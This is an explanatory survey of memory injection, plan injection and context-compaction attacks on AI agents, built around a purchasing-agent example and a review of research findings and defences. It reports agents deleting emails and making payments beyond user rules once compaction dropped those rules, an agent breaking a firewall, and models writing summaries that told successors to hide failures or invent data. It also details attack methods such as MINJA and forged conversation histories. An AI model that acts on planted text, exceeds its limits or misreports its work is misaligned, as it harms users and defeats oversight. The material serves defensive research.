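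### Where manipulation ends

If Alder mistypes its own account number, the deposit goes astray just as it would after a fraud. Franklin and colleagues suggest that policymakers distinguish content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations from content designed to exploit it. The distinction is useful for deciding who should pay for the damage. It is less useful to the agent, which has access to the text but not to the author's intentions. Franklin and colleagues also say that traps are often indistinguishable from harmless persuasion.

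Researchers also disagree about what to call these cases. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that uses "data injection" for invented work experience hidden in a CV. Choi and colleagues consider this a different attack because the model correctly treats the claim as the applicant's own text and is misled only about whether it is true. The forged email misleads the model about who is speaking. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* uses a broader category that includes an email whose misinformation leads an agent to find and share its user's bank statements.

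OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares recognising a fully developed attack to "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. To do this, a filter would need a way to check whether Alder had really changed banks.

Someone building an agent may find it more useful to ask what information would expose the error. When an attacker forges a sender, the mail service already stores who sent each message, and ordinary software can look it up without using the model. This makes forged records the easiest of these problems to fix, even though current agents handle them badly.

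When the attacker writes under his own name and gives a false account number for Alder, a record of the number's origin can't show that the number is false. But a rule can still block the payment because the number came from an email and not from the company's supplier file. The same rule would catch Alder's typing error, so nobody has to decide whether the email was fraudulent.

Slanted praise is the hardest to deal with, because it may contain no false value to check. Here the user asked for the cheapest supplier, which offers some protection, since flattering reviews shouldn't matter much once the agent has three genuine prices. If the user had asked for the most reliable supplier, the agent would have had to rely on what people wrote about each company, including what the companies wrote about themselves.

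## Memory and plans that carry an attack forward

Suppose Birch, one of the suppliers that lost to Alder on price, hides a passage in its quote that gets the purchasing agent to save the note "Preferred supplier: Birch." The agent still pays Alder the deposit, as the user asked, and nothing looks wrong. A month later, the user asks it to order more parts. The agent loads its notes, finds the preference and orders from Birch. By then, Birch's quote is no longer in the context window, and the note looks like something the user told the agent.

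This is memory injection, an attack that puts false or hostile text into what an agent stores. For it to work, the software has to write the note, keep it and load it for a later task, and the model then has to act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this in two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U is the input to the first session, including Birch's email, and W is whatever decides what to add to the memory M. In the later session, R picks the stored items that seem relevant to the new request U′, and the model G uses both to produce its response y. The chance of success is again a product:

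P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

The attacker needs the agent to save the note only once. Suppose the agent saves Birch's note 10% of the time, loads it in 60% of later purchasing tasks and acts on it in half of those. Over 20 tasks, a single email would divert 0.1 × 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 orders on average. Birch would get about six orders if the agent saved the note and none otherwise.

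Some attackers can edit an agent's memory directly, for example after breaking into a database. Others can only get the agent to write to it, either by sending the agent a document or, if the agent serves several people, by using it themselves. In a study that gives the attacker direct access, P(written) is 1, so success rates will look higher than in a study where the attacker has to trick the agent into saving the text.

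### Getting the agent to write the note

Pulipaka and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls a document the assistant reads but has no access to the memory or to later conversations. They created 700 pairs, each consisting of an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory to plant. One language model wrote candidate attack texts, a second explained why the unsuccessful ones had failed, and the first tried again, until the researchers had a template that worked across many documents. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

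The researchers then tested 400 of the memories in new conversations, whether or not the model being tested would have stored them itself. According to the abstract, models took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of agent tasks once the software had retrieved the memory, but the introduction gives that range as the rate at which memories were retrieved. When all the stages were combined and a separate program managed the memory, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of conversational tests. Some defences reduced the number of false memories written, but they worked unevenly across models and against adaptive attacks.

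In the first session, the attack is an instruction injection, because the document contains an instruction to store something. The stored note is only a statement about the user. When the agent relies on that note in the second session, the effect is closer to Choi and colleagues' data injection, because the model accepts an outsider's text as a trusted record. A filter that searches for commands therefore has its best chance of catching the attack when the agent reads the document.

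The way an agent stores text also affects how likely an attack is to succeed. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that tested ten agents, found corruption rates of 55% to 67% without defences, although the same agents were 91% to 97% accurate on clean memories. Memories that kept each item intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising the items weakened the attack somewhat, and splitting them into separate facts weakened it more. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text from the user, and tool outputs are the easiest for outsiders to reach.

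*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier study, *Zombie Agents*, in which malicious web pages planted instructions in the memory of search agents. That attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so an ordinary step like deleting duplicates from memory would defeat it.

### Websites that ask to be remembered

Companies are already trying to plant notes like Birch's. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 distinct prompts to try to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance and health, and one was a security vendor.

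Most of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a pre-typed request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate these buttons. The makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

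The link fills in the box where the user would type, so the planted text arrives as the user's own message. Even an assistant that perfectly distinguished users from web pages would treat the request as the user's, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't help. The user's only warning is the text of the link.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The attackers were real businesses in every case, so a defence that looks for criminals' websites would have missed them all.

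### How a note reaches later tasks

Some agents search their memory for items that resemble the current request, so an attacker can reword a false memory to make it more likely to be retrieved. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model propose rewrites. Among those that kept the original meaning, they chose the one whose embedding was closest, on average, to a set of likely future requests. Birch's note, for example, would probably be retrieved more often if it mentioned parts, orders and quotes.

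Other agents load all of their saved memory. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* compared Hermes with OpenClaw and found that poisoned notes carried over to later sessions in both agents, but Hermes was much more vulnerable. Once Hermes saves a note, it reaches every later task in the role with the most authority. The paper also concluded that the freedom to write and retrieve memories, which helps agents with long tasks, makes them easier to poison.

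Time alone doesn't seem to weaken a stored attack. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) put up to eight unrelated sessions between planting a memory and running the task it targeted. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time.

### One memory, many users

A false note in a personal assistant's memory affects one person's tasks, but if several people share an agent's memory, one of them can attack the rest. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers.

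The attacked agents store past questions together with the reasoning that answered them. For each new question, the software retrieves the most similar records and shows them to the model as examples to follow. Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B. The agent follows the remark in its reasoning, looks up patient B, and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, gradually shortening the remark. The agent keeps making the substitution because it copies its own earlier records. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about patient A, each answered with patient B's data. When another user asks about patient A, the software retrieves those records and the agent makes the same substitution.

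Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old models. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agents then produced the attacker's intended reasoning for 76.8% of the targeted questions. The attack depends on the shared memory, so if an agent kept each user's records apart, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. These agents also decided what to keep partly from user feedback, so an attacker could rate their own records favourably.

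*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) describes an attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS stores all users' conversations, from every platform, in one database and reloads recent ones as context. The researchers sent an agent a Discord message that imitated the format of this history and included a fake exchange in which the agent had agreed to send all transfers to the attacker's address. The message ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but the software stored the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attacker's address.

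That transfer took place on a test network with no real money. The researchers had already added their own defence against planted requests, which marked outside text as data and told the model not to act on it. The defence stopped a simple request for money posted on X, but it didn't stop the false history. It also failed when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer, apparently because the model treated the malicious request as another such transfer. So even a true memory can help an attacker by making an unusual action look routine.

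### False histories and CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure how far agents trust their own history. The benchmark extends AgentDojo with a simulated memory and contains 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks cover basic transfers, trading, and voting in online organisations. An attack might try to change which currency an agent trades or how it votes.

The benchmark puts the false memory straight into the context, so its memory results measure only P(used | retrieved) and don't test the write or the retrieval. This matters because the researchers say they are mainly concerned with attackers who have to work through the agent. In a separate demonstration, they did edit a database directly, and the agent sent a test transfer to the wrong address.

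They ran the multi-step tasks on four models, using the same core text for memory injection and prompt injection. Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant model, prompt injection almost never worked, while memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers presented the text. They put the memories alongside the user's request, under a neutral heading about past plans and actions, but put the prompt injections in tool outputs, inside a message marked as important. That wrapper had been the most successful in AgentDojo's tests, but it is also conspicuous. The comparison is realistic, since agents often load memories this way, but it doesn't show whether models trust the memories because they look like history or because of where they are placed in the context.

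Instructions in the system prompt helped much less against memory injection than against prompt injection. One version of these instructions required the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction, but agents often went ahead without asking in the voting tasks, where the false memories were the most manipulative. One false memory was that the vote was already approved and needed no confirmation.

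The later conference version of *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* adds tests of three detectors on an agent running GPT-4o. The best, Llama Prompt Guard 2, missed about half the malicious memories. DataSentinel caught the fewest and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. The researchers suggest the detectors look for commands, whereas a false history reads like a record of commands the agent has already accepted.

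Additional training worked best. Patlan and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-14B on about 2,200 blockchain requests, which they extended with memory attacks, and on 3,000 harmless requests. They then tested it with 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks:

| | Attack success rate | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 83.9% | 44.6% |
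| With a security prompt | 55.4% | 83.9% | 19.0% |
| After additional training | 1.7% | 87.1% | 85.1% |

The retrained Qwen model also did slightly better at its ordinary work. But the test attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data, the tasks needed only one step, and nobody tried to break the model with a new kind of false memory. This is a reason for caution, because the models in Wang and colleagues' role-training experiments learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning which text had authority.

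### Stored preferences that choose the tools

A false memory can also change how an agent works without changing any fact it relies on. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a memory control-flow attack, where control flow is the sequence of tools an agent calls. The attacker uses ordinary conversations to get the agent to store a rule, such as always using a particular tool. If the purchasing agent normally checks a supplier's account number before paying, a stored preference for paying first would defeat the check.

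The experiment used 36 tools from each of two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, with a safe and a risky version of each tool. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once the malicious rule was in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of new sessions and broke a required order of steps in 53% to 69%. With an empty or harmless memory, they never did either.

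The researchers' default system prompt told agents to give stored preferences priority over default guidelines. Removing that sentence barely helped, and the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time on LangChain. Labelling the risky tool as harmful didn't help either, and adding 100 harmless memories lowered the success rate to no lower than 92%. When the software summarised conversations before saving them, the summaries kept the rule only 61% to 64% of the time, but the attack worked whenever they did.

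Correcting the agent in conversation gave no lasting protection either. The correction left the stored rule in place, so in every test the agent went back to the risky tool once a later task retrieved the rule. Similarly, the purchasing agent may go back to favouring Birch after a user tells it to stop, unless someone deletes the note.

These rates are very high, but the attacker in this study speaks to the agent much as its user would, and memory is meant to help an agent follow its user's stated tool preferences. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly a stored rule steers an agent than of how easily a stranger's email could install one.

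Xu and colleagues also tested a defence that stores the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately. A stronger version added an instruction that the developer's rules always take priority. The table shows the share of tests in which the agent still chose the risky tool.

| Framework and defence | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, one memory | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
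| LangChain, separate memories | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
| LangChain, separate memories and priority rule | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, one memory | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex, separate memories | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex, separate memories and priority rule | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

Separating the memories gave little protection until the agent had a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Even then, the defence depended on the model obeying that rule, which Claude nearly always did on LangChain but usually didn't on LlamaIndex. When the defence failed, the agent had typically read both the developer's rule and the planted preference, and treated the preference as the rule.

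### Tampering with a plan

An agent can carry an attack forward within a single task, too. Agent-E, a web-browsing agent, keeps no memory between sessions. At the start of each task, its planning model writes a list of steps, which it rereads and adjusts as another model carries them out. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues added their own steps to that list, an attack they call plan injection. They also planted false entries in the stored history of Browser-use, a browsing agent without a separate planner. Both agents used GPT-4o for their main decisions.

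The attacker in these tests edits the stored text directly. The researchers argue this is realistic because many browsing agents keep their context on the user's machine or with an outside storage company, where a malicious browser extension or a careless configuration could expose it. They didn't test whether a web page could get the planner to write the extra step itself.

A bare order to send the user's address to an unfamiliar website never worked on Agent-E, because the planner compared it with the user's request and rejected it. Injected steps related to the task worked better. The most effective attacks, called context-chained injections, added steps that led from the task to the theft. For a recipe search, the added steps were to find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and send the address to the attacker's site. The purchasing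 agent might similarly accept a plan to check delivery times, which requires sending the delivery address to a "delivery calculator" run by the attacker.

In tests of private data theft on Agent-E, task-related steps succeeded 35.6% of the time and context-chained steps 53.3%. That is an increase of 17.7 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms, not 17.7% as the abstract states.

The study ties its claim of "up to 3x" higher success to two different comparisons. The abstract compares plan injections with similar prompt injections, while the list of contributions compares context-chained injections with those unrelated to the task. The Browser-use results fit the second comparison, with success rates of 63% for context-chained injections and 19% for unrelated ones. Plan and prompt injections were about equally effective on undefended agents, with success rates above 80%. Plan injections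 did better only after the researchers added warnings to the system prompt and marked web content as data. Those defenses stopped most prompt injections but didn't cover the plan, and context-chained attacks still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E.

Task-related steps changed Agent-E's answers on 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones. A planted preference for Birch should therefore do more harm when the user asks for the best supplier than when they ask for the cheapest.

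### Recording where a memory came from

Most of these attacks work because the stored text no longer shows who wrote it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tests a defence that labels each entry with its origin when the agent writes it. A value from an untrusted origin can't determine a consequential choice, such as where to send data, unless the system has explicitly raised the value's trust status. The note about Birch would stay marked as text from a supplier's email, however many sessions later the agent read it.

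The researchers reproduced four published memory attacks on eight models. None of 1,152 attempts succeeded with the defence, compared with 38.2% without it, and the agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks in both conditions. When the researchers instead had a language model judge the content of memories in one of the attacks, which steals data, 43.8% of attempts still succeeded. The defence uses an origin label, so it does not have to decide whether text looks malicious, as the judge did.

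The test used published attacks that nobody had adapted to this defence. It also concerned actions with a clear value to check, such as the address that receives the data. If the purchasing agent only recommends Birch to its user, there may be no such value, and the false preference could still shape the advice. To prevent that, someone would have to stop the note from being saved or find and delete it, which depends on the developer's rules for the memory.

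## Summaries, hand-offs and long contexts

After the purchasing agent has paid the deposit, Alder sends drawings, delivery schedules and revised terms until the agent's context window is nearly full. The software then compacts the history into a summary.

Suppose the summary reads: "User wanted three quotes compared and a €2,000 deposit paid to the cheapest. Alder was cheapest and has the deposit. Next: handle Alder's remaining paperwork." All of this is true, but it omits the user's instruction to "Ask me before paying anything larger." When Alder's invoice for €6,000 arrives, the agent treats it as paperwork and pays. The agent would still have had that instruction if the full history had been in its context window.

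No attacker was involved. But a summary that omits a user's rule can also include a stranger's text, which the agent may then mistake for its own notes or the user's words.

### How summaries lose rules

Most popular agents compact their context by having a model summarize it, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Developers usually ask the model to keep rules in the summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction used by the coding agent Codex, which is to write a "handoff summary for another LLM" that includes constraints and user preferences.

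Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens when an agent loses a rule. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

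Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). The researchers also repeated the test with the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is good evidence that the missing rule caused many of them. The agent still deleted emails in those 13 sessions, so restoring a rule doesn't guarantee obedience. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting spam and promotional emails, and a restated rule would have conflicted with that task.

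The experiment followed a February 2026 report by Meta's director of AI alignment that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues' results show that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but not that it caused hers.

Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so there is no obvious way for it to recover a rule once it has been left out.

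About 36% of rules survived ten compactions. If every compaction had the same independent chance of losing a rule, about 31%, only 3% would have survived. A likely reason for the difference is that models vary so much, and a model that keeps a rule once will probably keep it again. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. According to the researchers, this is because an agent can rediscover what it is building from its own files, whereas a rule about how to behave, such as "Ask me before paying anything larger", often exists only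 in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses in a harsher test, with only 17% of rules surviving on average. They inserted rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, many stitched together from separate exchanges, and mostly used small open-weight models to write the summaries. The 81% figure is probably the better guide to current coding agents. In both studies, instructions about how to work were among those lost most often.

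A developer could easily miss a restriction lost in compaction, because a score that measures only the finished work doesn't reveal that it's missing. Salle and colleagues found that task scores barely changed with the compaction threshold for the two models that had windows of about a million tokens and compacted regularly. But in their runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why it started.

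### Planted text with the user's authority

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the summary into the new context as a user message. Codex adds a sentence saying that another language model wrote the summary, but still gives the message the user role.

Compaction can defeat defences that rely on the user's messages to decide what an agent may do. One is Progent, the rule-based checker from Choi and colleagues' comparison of defences. In Fei and colleagues' version, a model writes new rules for each request, based on the latest user message. In their leading example, the user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked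 a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

To find out what caused this, the researchers varied the text that Progent treated as the request:

| Text treated as the request | New permissions granted | Attacker's account named in them |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" message alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
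| User's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Summary without the planted text | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| "Please continue", with the full summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The summary led to new permissions only when it took the user's place. In those cases, the planted text determined whether the permissions named the attacker.

The summary's message role also seems to affect the agent itself. A separate test used a defence that puts markers around tool outputs. The agent made the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 cases when the summary was a user message, and in 5 of 64 when it was a marked tool result. The markers came with a warning to ignore instructions inside them, so the role was not the only difference.

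These results are limited partly because an old model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries and ran the agent. Progent also normally writes its rules once per session, so a later summary would not affect them. Fei and colleagues had it write new rules because the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks under the rules written for the first request, compared with 41 under new ones.

Newer models recognise planted instructions much better. When GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, they flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. An attacker can avoid the flag by writing no instruction. In another test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules based on the summary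 permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the rules and 59% when another did, while rules based on the user's own words never permitted it. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini under the summary-based rules paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose a system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it permits payment to the account in a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

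p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance between genuine and forged notices of Alder's bank details is 0.1. A system that accepts 95% of the genuine notices must then accept at least 85% of the forged ones. Genuine notices rarely contain orders to an AI model, so the distance is larger for planted instructions, which makes them easier to catch.

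This is data injection again, but compaction makes it worse. Before compaction, role labels separate the account number the user typed from the one in the notice, but the summary puts both in a single user message.

### Reports from other agents

The source of a claim can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. A sub-agent returns only a condensed report of what it read. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because it keeps the details of the search out of the main agent's context, but those details may include evidence that a claim came from someone with an interest in it. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a sub-agent to research Birch. The sub-agent reads Birch's website and reports that "Birch is the most reliable supplier in the region". The main agent then receives Birch's advertising claim as the sub-agent's own finding.

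Text can also gain authority when a main agent passes it to a sub-agent. In 78 Claude Code transcripts that Fei and colleagues examined, the main agent's instructions reached the sub-agent as a user message. If planted text had shaped those instructions, the sub-agent would have little reason to doubt them. It might also be able to carry them out, since Li and colleagues found in their comparison of agents with operating systems that sub-agents inherit the main agent's permissions.

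The hand-off between sessions is another weak point. When Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI resumed work from a saved transcript, all three accepted a forged entry in it as a user message. An attacker would first need a way to alter the transcript file, perhaps through the agent's own file tools.

These findings show that the routes exist, but not how often an attack would pass through them. Fei and colleagues list sub-agent reports among the settings still to be measured.

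*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied hand-offs without an attacker. An agent worked on a simulated office or coding task, wrote a summary and was replaced by a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the system prompt and the summary. A separate record showed which actions needed approval and whether anyone had given it. Two AI reviewers looked for summaries that contradicted the record.

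False approvals were rare. Reviewers confirmed one false approval in 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 in 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b, though they read only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so they may have missed some. The next copy sometimes acted on a false approval. When Chu reran these cases from the hand-off with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Editing other sentences made no difference (25 in 120), and copies that received the full history took no unauthorised actions.

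This is fairly good but narrow evidence that the false sentences mattered. Chu chose to combine the two sets of runs after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task. In a later set, the same edit reduced unauthorised actions only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

### Does a long history weaken the goal?

Keeping the whole history avoids any risks from summarizing it, but a long history may itself cause goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from what its user asked for. Weaker recall as the context window fills could contribute, though Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and says models remain highly capable with long contexts.

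A model can fail to recall a detail without abandoning its goal. For example, it might miss a delivery date on page 40 but still follow an instruction to ask before paying. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, the agent followed the user's rule in all 100 sessions until compaction, by which point the context had reached 100,000 tokens. Chu's agents also behaved better with the full history than with a summary, though on shorter tasks. In these two experiments at least, replacing the history did more harm than letting it grow long.

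*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of drift without an attacker. A user asked an OpenClaw agent for a basic security check. In steps that each seemed reasonable, the agent changed the firewall, restarted services and left the system inaccessible. The paper attributes this to an ambiguous request. This is a single case with no shorter session for comparison, so it doesn't show that the session's length caused the drift.

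In Wang and colleagues' tests on tool-using agents, summaries kept about 90% of rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long and far fewer when it was 100,000. Compacting early might therefore make each summary more faithful, but it would also require more summaries, each of which could lose the rule. Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions, so their results don't show which effect is stronger over a whole session. Salle and colleagues' results give a reason for caution about compacting early, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on a research task when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it could wait until 260,000 or more.

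### Accidents that an attacker can cause

*Governance Decay* (2026) gives a way to measure how much harm compaction does by accident:

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

Here v is the probability that the model M breaks a rule in the history H when given a forbidden request r, and C(H) is the compacted history. The request and the model stay the same, so any difference in v comes from compaction. The email experiment didn't measure quite this, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction.

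The paper then describes how an attacker could cause the same loss on purpose. The attacker controls only material that the agent reads, such as a tool output, and plants an instruction there that makes the model leave the user's rule out of its summary. Alder could remove the spending limit this way and then send an ordinary invoice. The agent could then pay the invoice with neither the rule nor the planted instruction in its context.

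Chu's results suggest that an attacker might not need an instruction. In 21 of the 42 false approvals found on new tasks, someone without authority had commented that no approval was necessary, as in "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron runs programs on a schedule), and the comment then appeared in the summary as permission. A supplier could easily write "payments under €10,000 don't need sign-off" in an email. Another 18 false approvals followed a real approval that someone had later withdrawn, which is harder for an outsider to arrange. The tasks were simulated, and each included a tempting action that the rules or the record didn't allow, so these counts don't show how often false approvals happen in ordinary work.

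Sometimes the model itself writes the bad instruction. Chu describes OpenAI reports of models that, during training, wrote summaries telling their successors to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said improved grading lowered the rate in later runs.

Keeping the user's exact words outside the summary helps prevent both accidental and deliberate loss of rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy rules from the user's messages into a separate list, which the software added to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules. The small model never read tool outputs, so an attacker couldn't use a supplier's email to directly instruct it to omit a rule. Fei and colleagues gave Progent only the user's authenticated messages, and no attack succeeded in 40 episodes while the agent read the summary.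 Either method would preserve the purchasing agent's spending limit but couldn't show that an account number was genuine, because the user never gave one and the agent had to take it from an email.

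## Training models and filtering inputs

The least disruptive way to protect the purchasing agent is to keep its design, with suppliers' emails in the same context window as the user's request, and make the model better at ignoring instructions from outsiders. The developer can train the model to rank its sources, mark outsiders' text, or run a filter that looks for attacks before the model reads anything. Companies often combine these methods. Microsoft uses hardened system prompts, a marking technique called spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

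### Training a model to rank its sources

Most of the training methods use the same kind of example. A developer takes a trusted instruction x, such as "Summarise this quote", and some data d, in this case the quote. The developer then inserts an attacker's instruction a into the data, which gives d ⊕ a. The correct answer y is the one the model would have given if a had not been there. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

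L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x, d ⊕ a)]

Here π_θ(y | …) is the probability that the model answers y, and E is the average over all examples. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability despite the planted text.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used examples like these in 2024 to teach a model the instruction hierarchy. They also trained it to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Without those examples, it could have learned to ignore everyone but the developer. For tool outputs, they trained the model to ignore every instruction. That rule is easy to train, but it isn't always what the user wants. If Alder's quote asks customers to put a reference number on the transfer, the purchasing agent should do so.

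StruQ, a 2024 method by Chen, Piet and colleagues, uses the same loss but also has software put the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers. The software deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the exact boundary, although text that resembles it may still get through.

SecAlign, a later method by some of the same researchers, also shows the model the answer it should avoid. Let c be the whole context, y⁺ the answer to the user's instruction and y⁻ the answer to the planted one. The loss is

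L(θ) = −E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y⁺|c) / π₀(y⁺|c)) − β·log(π_θ(y⁻|c) / π₀(y⁻|c)))]

π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ than it was before, and less likely to give y⁻. StruQ's loss lowers the probability of the hijacked answer only indirectly, by raising that of the correct one.

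Other researchers have changed how the model receives its text. A model normally converts a token t into the same list of numbers, e(t), whoever wrote it. One method adds a vector s_r that depends on the role r, and another, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation R to every token of data:

e′(t) = e(t) + s_r  or  e′(t) = R·e(t)

Every word of a supplier's email then carries a mark that the supplier can't remove. The model still has to learn what the mark means through training. The software also has to identify which text is data, which becomes difficult once the agent has copied a supplier's claim into its own notes. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion used models with ordinary tags, so they don't show whether a mark on every token would withstand imitation better.

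All these methods share the weakness that Wang and colleagues' role-training experiments exposed. The losses above reward a model equally for memorising familiar attacks and for recognising where a text came from, but only recognising the source should protect it against unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues cite work that found models detecting injections through shallow cues such as matching words.

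A developer can respond by generating new attacks throughout training. OpenAI describes such an approach in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), named after an automated attacker that it trained through self-play, a process in which models improve by competing. An idealised objective for this kind of training is

min_θ max_φ E[s(θ, a)], with a drawn from q_φ

The attacker q_φ produces the attack text a, and s is 1 if the attack succeeds against the model and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the attacker's parameters φ to raise the success rate and the model's parameters θ to lower it. The developer also has to reward ordinary work, because otherwise the model could prevent every attack from succeeding by doing nothing. OpenAI built GPT-Red partly because its latest models scored too close to perfect on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress.

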